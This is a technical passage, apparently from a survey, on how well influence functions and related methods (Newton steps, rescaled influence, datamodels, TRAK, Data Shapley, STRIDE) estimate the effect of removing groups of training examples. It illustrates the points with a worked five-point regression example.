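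Removing C lowers the slope by 3/10, slightly more than removing A does (2/7). The influence estimate is also larger for C (3/11) than for A (2/11). The summed estimate is therefore larger for A and C (5/11) than for A and B (4/11). But removing A and B lowers the slope more, by 4/3 compared with 5/6 for A and C. Removing A and B takes the slope from 1 to −1/3, and the prediction changes sign because C is the only example left that counteracts D and E.

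| Pair removed | True change in slope | Additive estimate | Sum of the true single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −1.33 | −0.36 | −0.57 |
| A and C | −0.83 | −0.45 | −0.59 |
| D and E | +0.78 | +0.64 | +0.70 |

The true effects of the three pairs get smaller in magnitude down the table while the additive estimates get larger, so the estimates rank the pairs in reverse order.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an exact formula for a model with one slope. Removing a group lowers the slope by the members' total pull (x times the vertical distance above the line) divided by the curvature of the remaining points. The slope falls by 4/3 for A and B and by 5/6 for A and C. The additive estimate has the right numerator but always divides by 11. A group can have a large effect because its members pull hard or because they supply most of the curvature, and the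 additive estimate reflects only the pull.

### Leverage

Leverage measures a point's share of the curvature. For a line through the origin, it is the point's x² divided by the sum of x² over all training points, so A and B each have a leverage of 4/11 and the other three points each have 1/11. If a point's y rises by 1, the fitted line at that point rises by the point's leverage. The leverages of all the training points add up to the number of parameters, which here is 1.

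The correction for a single point, dividing its influence by 1 − h, also works for a group in the one-slope model if h is the group's total leverage. The additive estimate is therefore too small by a factor of 3.67 for A and B, 1.83 for A and C, and 1.22 for D and E. It ranks the groups incorrectly because these factors differ; if every group had the same factor, the ranking would be correct.

Correcting each member's score with its own leverage before adding gives the last column of the table, which is still in the wrong order. For A and B, the additive estimate misses the true effect by 0.97. Correcting the two single scores removes only 0.21 of this error. The other 0.76 is interaction, the part of the group effect that is missing even from the sum of the exact single effects.

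*Most Influential Subset Selection* works out how large the interaction gets when a group consists of identical points. If there are c copies with leverage h each, removing all of them has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For A and B this is 14/3, and 14/3 × 2/7 gives the true 4/3. The ratio is always larger than c, and it grows without limit as ch approaches 1, because the removal then leaves almost nothing to hold the parameter in place. With a leverage of 0.1, removing two copies has 2.25 times the effect of removing one, five copies 9 times, and nine copies 81 times. With a leverage of 0.001, ten copies have 10.09 times the effect, and adding is nearly right. For copies, then, what matters is their combined leverage and not how many there are.

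### Amplification and cancellation

*Most Influential Subset Selection* uses the term amplification for a group effect much larger than the sum of the members' separate effects. In linear regression, amplification depends on the cross-leverage between points, which is how much the fitted value at one point changes when another point's y rises by 1. Near-copies have high cross-leverage. If cross-leverage is zero for every pair in a group, the members' separate effects add up exactly to the group's effect.

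The opposite is cancellation, where removing a whole group has less effect than removing only part of it. This is expected when some members raise the prediction and others lower it, but it can also happen when each removal on its own pushes the prediction the same way. That is impossible in a model with only a slope, but adding an intercept makes it possible with just five points: P at (−1, 2), Q at (1, 0.5), R at (1, 1.5) and two more at (0, −2). The best-fitting line is flat at zero. Removing P lowers the prediction at x = 0.5 by 0.5, and removing Q lowers it by 0.25. Removing both lowers it by only 0.25, less than removing P alone.

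While P is present, Q lies above the line and pulls it up. Without P, the line tilts up to the right and passes above Q, so Q pulls it down, and removing Q raises the prediction again. The influence estimates for removing P and Q individually are falls of 0.14 each. Their sum, 0.29, is close to the actual effect of removing both only because two errors offset each other. The estimates understate both individual effects, and adding them ignores that the effects partly cancel when both points are removed.

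### The sum on real data

These examples are tiny, and their points have far more leverage than most points in real datasets. Koh and colleagues tested the sum on five real datasets: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, handwritten digits, and sentences about chemicals and diseases. The training sets had between 1,800 and 55,000 points. Every model was a logistic regression with regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small.

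They built groups in seven ways:

- points with similar values of one randomly chosen feature
- points from the same cluster when grouped by all features
- points from the same cluster when grouped by gradients
- random points from one class
- random points from the whole dataset
- points with large positive influence on the loss of a particular test point
- points with large negative influence on that loss

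For the last two methods, the researchers used six test points, three chosen at random and three on which the model did worst. Each method produced groups in 100 different sizes, from 0.25% to 25% of the training data, which made 1,700 groups for most datasets. The researchers added up the influences of each group's members and then retrained the model without that group.

They compared the estimated and actual effects on the model's raw score on a test point, the loss on that point, and the total loss on the removed points. The last needs a separate calculation for each group, because the target changes with the group. The rank correlation was between 0.89 and 0.99 throughout. The estimated sizes were often badly wrong, and usually too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to reduce the test loss.

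A correlation of 0.89 or more is impressive for groups of up to a quarter of the data, since the derivation gives no reason to expect it, and the researchers were surprised by it. But the experiment's design made a high correlation easier to get. The groups differed a hundredfold in size, and 1,200 of the 1,700 consisted of points chosen for their extreme influence. Both choices spread the effects over a wide range, where even a rough estimate can rank the groups well. Comparing two suppliers that provided similar amounts of data is harder.

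### Why the ranking usually survives, and how it can fail

Koh and colleagues could prove only for special cases that the estimate tracks the true effect. If the group consists of copies of a single point, the true effect lies approximately between the estimate and the estimate times 1 + σ/λ, where σ is the largest curvature of the training loss in any direction and λ is the strength of the regularisation. Regularisation adds curvature that remains when points are removed, so strong regularisation keeps the ratio of true to estimated effect close to 1 for every group. The correlations rose with stronger regularisation, as this would suggest. In the main experiments, however, λ was small compared with σ, so the theory allowed the ratio to vary much more between groups than it did. The analysis does not explain why the ratio varied less on real datasets.

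Even that bound fails for general groups, as the researchers showed with two artificial datasets. One had 120 points in 60 dimensions, from two overlapping classes. They searched for the pairs of points where influence was most wrong about the direction in which the parameters would move. To judge this, they used a more accurate approximation that recalculates the curvature after the removal. They then solved for a test point on which the two methods' predictions were almost uncorrelated, and for some pairs the predictions had opposite signs. Because the researchers picked both the pairs and the test point to make influence fail, this proves that such failures are possible but doesn't show how common they are.

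The other dataset had only four distinct points, two on each of two perpendicular axes, with many copies of each. Each group consisted of copies of a single point. The estimate was always too small, but by very different factors on the two axes, so a group with a low estimate could have a large effect. This is the same failure as with A, B and C. It only requires some groups to supply most of the curvature in their direction while others don't, so there is no need to search for an unlucky test point.

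### Labelling rules and crowdworkers

Koh and colleagues also applied the sum to groups that existed before the analysis. The sentences about chemicals and diseases had labels from 28 labelling functions, rules that either label a sentence or abstain. Other researchers had derived these rules from people's written explanations. Each group contained the sentences that one rule had labelled, and ranking the groups by their estimated effects on overall test loss gave the same order as ranking them by their actual effects.

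Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. This is at least partly because each rule gives only positive or only negative labels, so removing a broad rule shifts the balance between the classes. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people writing rules should favour breadth over accuracy.

The second case was MultiNLI, a dataset of 392,702 sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the sentences agree, contradict each other or do neither. Each group consisted of the examples contributed by one of 380 crowdworkers. The rank correlation between the estimated effects and those measured by retraining was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. That is lower than for the constructed groups but probably a better guide to practice, because nobody chose these groups for their extreme influence.

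The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence. The most prolific worker wrote 35,000 examples, about 9% of the dataset, and had negative influence. The paper's main text reports that retraining without those examples made test performance worse, which conflicts with the appendix's statement that the worker had lowered performance on many genres. By the paper's definition, removing examples with negative influence on the loss should reduce the loss, which fits the appendix. Workers also tended to improve performance on one set of genres, such as fiction and face-to-face conversation, and lower it on another, such as travel writing and government documents, or the reverse.

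All of these models were logistic regressions, whose loss has a single minimum and whose Hessian needs no adjustment. The MultiNLI model was also weak, with 50.4% accuracy on a three-way classification task. Koh and colleagues left open whether the correlations would hold for neural networks, where Wang and colleagues describe the agreement between EK-FAC influence and retraining as only modest.

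## Correcting the estimate for interactions

The additive estimate misses interactions in how the parameters respond to the weights and in how the target responds to the parameters. Each needs its own correction, and only the first matters in the running example.

### One Newton step

The derivation of influence dropped one term, the change in curvature that the removal itself causes. Keeping that term and removing the group S completely gives a different movement of the parameters:

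Δ = (H − (1/n) sum of ∇²L(z) over S)⁻¹ · (1/n) (sum of ∇L(z) over S).

The matrix in the first bracket is the curvature from the remaining examples. The formula is a single step of Newton's method on the loss over those examples, starting from the trained model. Newton's method minimises a function by fitting a quadratic to it at the current point and moving to the quadratic's minimum.

With squared error the loss is quadratic, so one step lands exactly on the retrained model. For A and B, the remaining curvature is 3 instead of 11, and the step is −4/3, which is the true change. In logistic regression the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the step is only approximate, but it is usually still very good. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) traces this observation to the statistician Daryl Pregibon, who noticed in 1981 how accurate the step was for removing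 single points. Koh and colleagues used the same step as their more accurate approximation when they searched for pairs on which influence fails.

The Newton step takes more computation than influence because it needs a new matrix inverse for each group, while influence reuses one inverse for every group. The Newton estimates are also not additive, so an analyst can't find the most influential group by sorting individual scores.

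### Adding correction terms one at a time

A cheaper idea is to go part of the way from influence to the Newton step. In the one-slope model, if h is the group's total leverage, the true effect is the additive estimate times

1/(1 − h) = 1 + h + h² + h³ + …

Influence uses only the first term, 1, a second-order estimate uses 1 + h, and so on. An estimate with k terms misses a fraction hᵏ of the true effect.

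A and B have a total leverage of 8/11, so the terms shrink slowly. The second-order estimates of the fall in the slope are 0.628 for A and B and 0.661 for A and C, so A and C still wrongly rank higher. The third-order estimates are 0.820 and 0.755, which corrects the ranking of these two pairs, but D and E (0.773) wrongly stay above A and C until the fourth term. The estimate for A and B needs ten terms to come within 5% of the true value. The series converges most slowly for high-leverage groups, which most need correcting.

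*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) derives a second-order estimate along a different path. The series above lowers the group's weight and leaves the other examples' weights unchanged, while this method raises the other weights to keep the total constant. Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change where the loss is lowest, so both paths end at the same retrained model, but an estimate that stops after two terms depends on the path.

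If p is the share of the training set in the group, their first-order term is the additive estimate divided by 1 − p. Their second-order term depends on how the group's average curvature compares with the average over the whole dataset. In the running example p is 2/5, and the formula gives 0.937 for A and B, 0.826 for A and C, and 0.675 for D and E. All three pairs are now in the right order, but the estimate for A and B is still 30% too small.

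This success is fragile because it depends on p. Adding a thousand training points at (0, 0) would change neither the slope nor any existing point's leverage, since those points contribute nothing to the gradient or the curvature. But it would make p almost zero, and the estimates would return to about 0.628 and 0.661. The choice of path helps when a group is a large part of the dataset, but does little for a small coherent group that supplies most of the curvature in its direction.

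Basu and colleagues compared their estimate with the results of retraining logistic regression models, mostly using the loss on a misclassified test point. On MNIST, when they removed more than 36% of the data at random, the second-order term nearly always raised the correlation between estimated and measured effects by more than 40%. For groups from a single class, it raised the correlation by at least 15%, even when the groups were fairly small. It hardly changed the correlation for small random groups. Adding the term increased the average time to score an MNIST group from 16.7 to 28.2 seconds.

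On a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimate correlated significantly with the results of retraining. Both estimates were too small at every group size. The derivation needs a Hessian with positive curvature in every direction, which the network didn't have until the researchers added damping. Adding a higher-order term can't correct the error that comes from starting with the wrong curvature.

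### Rescaled influence

Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate a group's influence by taking a Newton step for each member separately and adding the results. In linear and logistic regression, this amounts to dividing each member's influence by 1 − h, where h is that member's leverage. For logistic regression, the leverage includes a factor of ŷ(1 − ŷ), where ŷ is the predicted probability, so examples with predicted probabilities near 0.5 have more leverage than those with probabilities near 0 or 1. All the scores can be computed from one inverse Hessian.

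In the running example, the rescaled estimate is the sum of the true effects of removing each example alone, so it wrongly ranks the pair A and C above the pair A and B. Rescaling accounts for the curvature lost when each example is removed alone, but not for what happens when A and B are removed together.

The method does surprisingly well on real data. Rubinstein and Hopkins trained logistic regressions to classify photographs, emails and sound recordings, using features from existing models for the images and sounds. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, some of it at random and some in groups of similar points, and retrained the models. Plain influence estimates were typically too small. The rescaled estimates were close to the retrained values in nearly every case and agreed with the full Newton step.

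The reason is the number of features. The sound dataset has 512 features and 1,600 training examples, so the average leverage could be as high as 0.32, and a point with that leverage needs its influence multiplied by 1.47. Correcting for leverage alone greatly improves the estimate. Also, two examples rarely point in nearly the same direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions, so removing one barely changes the leverage of another. According to the researchers' theory, rescaled influence on random data stays close to the Newton step as long as the group is much smaller than n/√d, where d is the number of parameters. Near-duplicates such as A and B violate the assumption behind this result.

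Rescaling also helps explain why influence ranks groups well but misjudges the size of their effects, a question Koh and colleagues left open. In random data, most examples need roughly the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The factors can differ more between real groups. In classifying cats and dogs, the relationship between influence and actual effect depended on the rule used to choose the group. Ranking these groups by influence gave the wrong order, but rescaled influence stayed accurate.

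The correction makes little difference when there are far more examples than features, or when regularisation is strong, because then nearly every leverage is small. The tests covered only logistic regression.

### How large the errors are

Later in the year, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) worked out how the errors grow. Earlier error bounds required the loss to curve upwards by some minimum amount everywhere. Logistic loss flattens out far from its minimum, so those proofs needed regularisation to supply that curvature. With the amount of regularisation that is best for prediction, the bounds grew with the dataset, which made them useless. The new proof needs enough curvature only near the Newton step.

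To get concrete numbers they analysed logistic regression on n examples with d normally distributed features, removing k examples, where both k and d are much smaller than √n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the average errors in the parameters for random groups are:

- kd/n² for the Newton step
- (k^(3/2) d^(1/2) + k^(1/2) d^(3/2))/n² for the distance between influence and the Newton step

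The distance divided by the Newton error is √(k/d) + √(d/k). For a model with d = 1,000 parameters and k = 10 removed examples, the error of the influence estimate is therefore roughly ten times that of the Newton step. The two errors are comparable only when k is close to d. For the worst possible group of a given size, the Newton step is clearly more accurate only if there are many more parameters than removed examples.

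The analysis also showed that rescaled influence corrects for the removal of only one example at a time, so it doesn't account for the overall fall in curvature when a large random group is removed. Rubinstein and Hopkins therefore multiply the sum by a further n/(n − k) and call the result doubly rescaled influence. This factor is the same as the 1/(1 − p) in Basu and colleagues' first-order term. When Rubinstein and Hopkins removed random groups from an artificial dataset of 65,536 examples and from a set of film reviews, the Newton step and doubly rescaled influence were both much more accurate than plain or singly rescaled influence, especially for large groups.

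The extra factor is the same for every group of a given size, so it can't change how those groups rank. The running example illustrates this and includes the other estimates so far.

| Estimated change in the slope | A and B | A and C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive estimate | −0.364 | −0.455 | +0.636 |
| Second-order, other weights fixed | −0.628 | −0.661 | +0.752 |
| Third-order, other weights fixed | −0.820 | −0.755 | +0.773 |
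| Second-order, Basu and colleagues | −0.937 | −0.826 | +0.675 |
| Rescaled influence | −0.571 | −0.586 | +0.700 |
| Doubly rescaled influence | −0.952 | −0.976 | +1.167 |
| Newton step (equal to retraining) | −1.333 | −0.833 | +0.778 |

### When the target is curved

Heo and colleagues leave the estimate of the parameters alone and improve the approximation of the target. Write u(z) = H⁻¹∇L(z) for the movement that influence attributes to example z, so that the estimated movement for a group is (1/n) times the sum of its members' u(z). To the additive estimate, Heo and colleagues add the next term of the expansion, which uses the target's own Hessian, H_f:

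estimate = additive estimate + (1/2n²) · sum of κ(a, b) over all a and b in S,

where κ(a, b) = u(a) · H_f u(b).

The sum covers every ordered pair of examples, including each example paired with itself. Strictly, only the terms for two different examples describe interactions, because a self-term would be present even in a group of one. A group of 400 has 400 self-terms and 159,600 terms for different examples, and in a coherent group the terms for different examples dominate the sum.

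If the target is a loss that curves upwards, κ(a, b) is positive when the two examples move the parameters in similar directions, as measured by their effect on the target. Adding both then lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate estimates, so the examples are redundant. If κ is negative, adding both lowers the loss by more than the sum, so the examples are complementary.

For logistic regression, κ is the model's error on a, times its error on b, times a measure of how similar their inputs are. The error is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 0 or 1. Two similar inputs with the same label have errors of the same sign, so κ is positive and the examples are redundant. If their labels differ, the errors have opposite signs and the examples are complementary, because together they locate the boundary between the classes. The same pattern appeared in tests on image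 classifiers, where the pairs of classes with the lowest average κ looked alike and the highest values came from pairs within one class.

The correction can miss redundancy between training examples, which limits its use for explanations. If the model fits two near-duplicate scans almost perfectly, its error on each is almost zero, so κ is almost zero too, and the correction doesn't capture the effect of removing both. This redundancy comes from how the parameters respond to the data, and the method keeps the ordinary influence estimate for that part. The model usually has larger errors on candidates it hasn't been trained on, so the correction should have a larger effect when someone is choosing data to add.

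In the running example the term is zero, because the target is the slope itself and so has no curvature as the slope changes. The term is not zero if the target is half the squared error at x = 1, where the true value is 2, but it helps little. Removing A and B raises this target by 2.22, and removing A and C raises it by 1.18. The additive estimates are 0.36 and 0.45, and the term raises them only to 0.43 and 0.56, still in the wrong order. It can't do better because it squares the estimated change in the slope, which is already far too small. Estimating that change with a Newton step and then adding the same term would give the exact result.

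### Tests on groups of similar examples

Despite this, the correction did well against retraining. Heo and colleagues used six combinations of dataset and model:

- handwritten digits (MNIST) with logistic regression and with a small neural network
- photographs of clothing with a small network
- CIFAR-10 photographs with ResNet-9
- two regression datasets, on the strength of concrete and the symptoms of Parkinson's disease, each with a small network

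They built each group by picking a random training example and adding the examples for which the model's outputs were most similar to its output for that one, 400 in all (100 for the small concrete dataset). For each combination, they retrained the model 50 times, leaving out a different group each time, and measured the change in average loss on test data.

The interaction-aware estimate had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six cases, with a largest improvement of 0.67 over the additive estimate. The correlation for plain influence ranged from strong on MNIST to almost none on the harder combinations. Basu and colleagues' term was unstable here, and adding it to the new estimate either barely changed the correlation or made it substantially worse.

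Part of the gain probably comes from using the average loss as the target. A trained model is already close to the lowest point of that loss, where the gradient is small, so the straight-line term is also small and the curvature accounts for more of the change. The improvement could be much smaller for a single patient's raw score. The results also cover only rankings of groups that were all the same size.

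### Choosing data for a language model

Heo and colleagues also use the pairwise terms to build a group. At each step, they add the candidate with the best estimated effect on the target, counting its influence, its self-term and its interactions with the examples already chosen. A candidate that resembles earlier choices gets a worse score, so the group becomes more varied without a separate rule for diversity.

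They applied this to the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers, they chose 13,534 (5%) for each of seven tasks, such as solving word problems or answering questions about a passage. They fine-tuned the original model on each selection, using five random seeds. The average score was 66.85 with the interaction terms, 63.00 with a random selection and 57.31 with the additive rule. The additive rule used the same pipeline without the interaction terms, so those terms account for the difference of more than nine points between the two methods.

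Much of the additive rule's poor average comes from one task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rule scored 19.35, against 46.75 for random selection. Over the other six tasks it averaged about 63.6, compared with 65.7 for random selection and 69.2 with the interaction terms. On those six tasks, the interaction terms still clearly help, but adding up influence scores does only about 2 points worse than random selection.

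The new method performed best on five of the seven tasks. On GSM8K, it scored 52.69, while two methods that choose examples resembling the task scored about 58. The researchers suggest that GSM8K's problems are so uniform that choosing near-matches works well.

The extra computation was negligible. Both influence rules took 31 GPU-hours, nearly all of it for preliminary fine-tuning and computing gradients. The selection itself took 0.07 GPU-hours per task.

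### The additive estimate as the centre of a cloud

Choi and colleagues examine what is lost when the influences of a group's members are added together. For each member of a group of m examples, they consider the parameters that influence would predict if the group consisted of m copies of that member. These predictions form a cloud of points in parameter space, and the centre of the cloud is the additive estimate for the real group. They also prove that the simplified objective behind influence equals the average squared distance to the points, measured using the curvature, plus a constant. Influence therefore replaces the cloud with the single point that minimises this average squared distance.

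In the running example, the points for A and C are slope changes of −0.364 and −0.545, and their average, −0.455, is the additive estimate. The points for C and D are far apart, at −0.545 and +0.636, and their average is +0.045.

Some evidence supports reading the spread of the cloud as a margin of error for small random groups, but not for large ones. When Choi and colleagues removed 1% of the data, the median rank correlation between the spread and the squared error was 0.865 for a logistic regression on photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), 0.701 for a network on MNIST and 0.525 for ResNet-9. When they removed 50%, all three correlations were below 0.15.

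The running example shows that the spread can't guarantee the estimate's accuracy. A and B are identical, so their cloud has no spread, yet their additive estimate is the worst in the table. C and D have a wide cloud, but their estimate is off by only 0.01. A coherent group can therefore have little spread and still have the largest interaction.

The cloud is more useful for correcting the estimate. Choi and colleagues give the contribution of each cluster in the group its own weight, since simply adding the contributions up returns the original estimate. They choose the weights by minimising an improved objective that includes the curvature lost when the examples are removed. In effect, this is a Newton step restricted to the clusters' directions. With two clusters, the final step is to solve two equations in two unknowns.

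A single cluster can only rescale the original estimate. That is enough in the running example, where there is only one direction and the best rescaling reproduces the Newton step. In models with more parameters, the estimate's direction can also be wrong. The researchers removed a random 30% of the data from Dogfish and predicted the changes in loss on individual test images. They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average change.

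| Estimate | Dogfish, 30% removed | MNIST, 10% removed | ResNet-9, 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive estimate | 0.862 | 0.978 | 0.891 |
| One weight for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.993 | 0.965 |
| Separate weights for two clusters | 0.945 | 0.995 | 0.975 |
| Correction in every direction | 0.990 | 0.999 | – |

On Dogfish, the second weight helps more than the first, raising R² from 0.891 to 0.945, and using ten clusters raises it to 0.983. On MNIST and ResNet-9, most of the gain comes from a single weight, so clustering adds little. The plain additive estimate already had rank correlations of at least 0.98, so the correction mainly improves the size of the estimates.

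These scores compare each estimate with the proximal Bregman response, which keeps the new model close to the trained one, rather than with full retraining. The groups were also random, and the effects of random groups are the easiest for influence functions to estimate.

Some clusters were extremely unequal in size. In one MNIST group of 6,000 images, the method put 3 images in one cluster and 5,997 in the other. Across the 100 MNIST groups, leaving out the smaller cluster's contribution lowered the median R² from 0.995 to 0.636. A few unusual examples can evidently account for much of a random group's effect, and averaging over all members would hide their contribution.

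### Choosing a correction

For linear and logistic regression, the Newton step is the best choice if the number of groups is manageable. It is exact for squared error, and it is the only method here that handles near-duplicates and high-leverage groups properly. It requires solving a new system of equations for each group, which is practical with a few thousand features but not with billions of parameters. Evaluating the target at the estimated parameters accounts for the target's curvature without a special formula.

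Rescaled influence is useful for tasks that need one score per example, such as searching through many possible groups. In these models it takes hardly any more computation than plain influence. The factor of n/(n − k) is worth including when groups are large and differ in size. The rescaled sum can still rank coherent groups in the wrong order, so an analyst should compute the Newton step for a few of them before trusting their totals.

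For neural networks, the evidence favours Heo and colleagues' pairwise term when the target is an average loss, especially when the aim is to choose data to add. The term takes almost no extra computation once the gradients are available. It does not help when the target is linear in the parameters, and it helps little with duplicates that the model has already fitted.

Cluster weights are useful when the size of an effect matters and a full Newton step is infeasible. Each cluster needs its own product with the inverse curvature, so two clusters take about twice as many of these products as the additive estimate, plus a pass over the removed examples to measure their curvature. Forming the clusters can be quick with ordinary distances between gradients instead of curvature-weighted ones. For 1% groups of MNIST, this change cut the median time from 59 seconds to 0.28 seconds, and it made almost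 no difference to accuracy in the settings where the two distances were compared.

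## Learning group effects from models trained on subsets

Influence and the Newton step both start from one trained model and calculate how its parameters would change. These calculations are least reliable for neural networks, whose loss often doesn't have the shape the derivation assumes. The alternative is to train many models on different subsets of the data, record the target for each model, and fit a function that predicts the target from the examples in the subset.

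### Datamodels

The standard version comes from Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*. For one test image, they draw a random subset S′ containing a fixed fraction α of the training set, train a new network on it and record the output. After many repetitions they fit

g(S′) = w₀ + sum of wᵢ over the examples i in S′.

The function g, called the datamodel, uses only which examples are present, not what they contain. The framework allows more complicated functions, but the researchers chose a linear one, so the predicted effect of removing a group is minus the sum of its members' weights.

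The recorded output is the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. A negative margin means a wrong answer. To find the weights, the researchers minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of |wᵢ|. This regression, called the Lasso, sets many weights to exactly zero, which suits the assumption that a prediction depends on only a few training examples. Without the penalty, a fit to 300,000 networks predicted margins for new subsets less accurately than a penalised fit to 10,000.

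For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the researchers trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the data and about 2.85 million more on subsets of other sizes. Each half-data network took 17 seconds on one GPU, so an eight-GPU machine could train 40,000 a day, or all 300,000 in about a week. Because each network can be run on any image, the researchers used the same networks to fit datamodels for all 60,000 training and test images. That works out to five half-data networks trained for each image explained.

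On new random halves, the predicted margins had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of 100 networks trained on each half. Pooling test images raises this correlation, since an easy image has a high margin whatever the subset, but the relationship was also strong for individual images.

Predicting the effect of removing a chosen group from the full training set is a harder test, because the datamodel weights are estimated from models trained on random halves of it. Ilyas and colleagues removed groups of 10 to 1,280 images, chosen by influence, similarity or datamodel weight. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a dataset of satellite photographs. This is a strong result for neural networks, although, as in Koh and colleagues' tests, the wide range of group sizes and the deliberately extreme groups make a high correlation easier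 to get.

A datamodel describes the training procedure rather than one particular network, because every recorded margin comes from a new training run. If a doctor uses a datamodel to ask about the hospital's network, the answer describes networks trained the same way in general.

### Replacing most of the training with gradients

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, get comparable scores from far fewer networks. Their method has five steps:

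1. Replace the network's output with a straight-line approximation around the trained parameters. Training then becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are the gradients of the output.
2. Multiply every gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it from millions of entries to k. Random projection roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and the regression needs nothing else.
3. Score each training example with a simplified version of the Newton step for removing one point.
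4. Average the results over several networks, each trained on a different random subset.
5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero.

If φᵢ is the projected gradient of training example i, φ that of the test example, and Φ the table of all the training examples' projected gradients, the third step gives

score of i = φ · (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The full Newton formula also divides by one minus a leverage term. Park and colleagues left this out because it made little difference in their tests, so TRAK lacks even the correction that rescaled influence makes for single points.

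The fourth step smooths out random differences between training runs and is also meant to help with near-duplicate examples. A network trained on a subset that contains only one of two near-duplicates depends on that one, so averaging over subsets gives both some credit.

Park and colleagues found that, across the image and text classifiers they tested, TRAK predicted the outputs of retrained models about as well as datamodels did, with over 100 times less computation on average.

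*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analysed the error that each approximation introduces for single training points. The error from the straight-line approximation can be as large as the effect itself. Projecting d parameters down to k numbers shrinks the score of a training point identical to the test point by a factor of about k/d, and the score of an unrelated point by about √(k/d). Strongly related points can still stand out, but by less, and the exact ranking can change substantially.

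TRAK is therefore better suited to finding influential points than to measuring a group's effect, since summing scores is reliable only if their sizes are accurate. The main theorems also assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples, which is not true of most large networks.

### Data Shapley and the credit for duplicates

Ghorbani and Zou's Data Shapley (2019) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players. Let v(S) be the model's performance after training on the set S, and let n be the number of training examples. The value of example i is

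φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the probability that, if the examples arrive in random order, exactly the members of S come before i, so the value of i is the average gain in performance when i arrives. The values of all the examples add up to the performance of the full model minus that of a model trained on no data. Calculating the values exactly requires training a model on each of the 2ⁿ subsets, so in practice people sample subsets, which still requires thousands of models.

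In the earlier example of two duplicates, the model needs only one of them to handle a type that makes up 10% of test cases. Whichever example arrives first raises accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each gets

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

With ten copies, each would get a value of 1. Averaging over subsets therefore recovers credit that the leave-one-out method misses. The two examples' values also add up to 10, the true effect of removing both. But removing just one has no effect, even though its value is 5.

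A datamodel's estimates depend on the size of the subsets. If each example enters a subset independently with probability α, and we ignore the Lasso penalty, a duplicate's weight is 10(1 − α), because it makes a difference only when its twin is absent. The predicted loss from removing both copies is then 18 points at α = 0.1, 10 at α = 0.5 and 5 at α = 0.75. The total at α = 0.5 happens to be right for two copies, but for three copies it is 7.5 instead of 10. Ilyas and colleagues likewise found that different subset sizes worked better for different kinds of removal.

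### Why better scores can't fix the sum

In the five-point regression, no set of individual scores can correctly predict every group's effect. Removing C alone lowers the slope slightly more than removing B alone (0.30 against 0.29), so C needs a larger score than B. But removing A and B lowers the slope by 1.33, while removing A and C lowers it by only 0.83. Since A is in both pairs, B now needs a larger score than C, and training more models can't resolve this contradiction.

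The subsets used for fitting determine whether a linear datamodel misranks the single points or the pairs. Fitting it to all 32 subsets, with a slope of 0 for the empty one, gives A and B weights of 0.76 each and C a weight of 1.13. This ranks the single points correctly but the two pairs incorrectly. Fitting it only to the 16 subsets that leave out at most two points gives A and B weights of 0.43 each and C a weight of 0.41, which ranks the pairs correctly but the single points incorrectly.

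A datamodel weight fitted to random halves of the training set estimates how much an example matters when a random half of the other data is missing. If a hospital withdraws its data, the missing examples aren't random, and the remaining examples may be poor substitutes for them. A datamodel could include a term for every pair of examples, but CIFAR-10's training set has 1.25 billion pairs.

### Imitating the subsets with small add-ons

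Training even a hundred copies of a large language model is usually too expensive. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, train small add-ons that are meant to imitate the effect of training on each subset. They assign every training example to 10 of 1,000 overlapping subsets. The model itself stays frozen, and for subset k they learn a steering operator that changes its raw output scores:

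new scores = old scores + B(h) aₖ.

Here h is the model's activations at a late layer, B is a small network that compresses them to 32 numbers, and aₖ is a matrix specific to the subset. Training balances three aims: each operator should improve predictions on text from its own subset, it should change little on other text, and the responses of all the operators together should be close to additive.

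To explain a prediction, the researchers apply all 1,000 operators and record how each changes the loss. They look for individual scores whose sums over the subsets match these changes. The largest setting has 11.4 million training examples, so there are far more unknown scores than measurements. Compressive sensing, a technique from signal processing, can solve such problems when nearly all the unknowns are zero. If only k of n scores matter, the number of well-designed measurements needed grows in proportion to k log(n/k). For 50 influential examples, k log(n/k) is about 617. The researchers find the scores with Lasso regression, as in a datamodel.

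The guarantee of exact recovery holds only if effects are additive, very few examples are influential and the measurements are accurate. In the fine-tuning experiments, the regression gave nonzero scores to a median of 16,732 to 80,672 examples per query, depending on the dataset, and 1,000 measurements are far too few to identify that many.

The measurements are also indirect. The paper's introduction describes the operators as fitted to the results of retraining, but according to its method section, training them requires no retrained models. With the listed settings, the operators' training draws about 160,000 examples from their subsets, at most 1.4% of the 11.4 million. So most examples' scores can't reflect anything an operator learned from those examples.

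Dagli and colleagues tested the method on four language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. They trained models on 256 random subsets, each with 30% of the data, and measured how well summed scores predicted the ranking of the resulting models' losses on 500 test texts. This rank correlation is called the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

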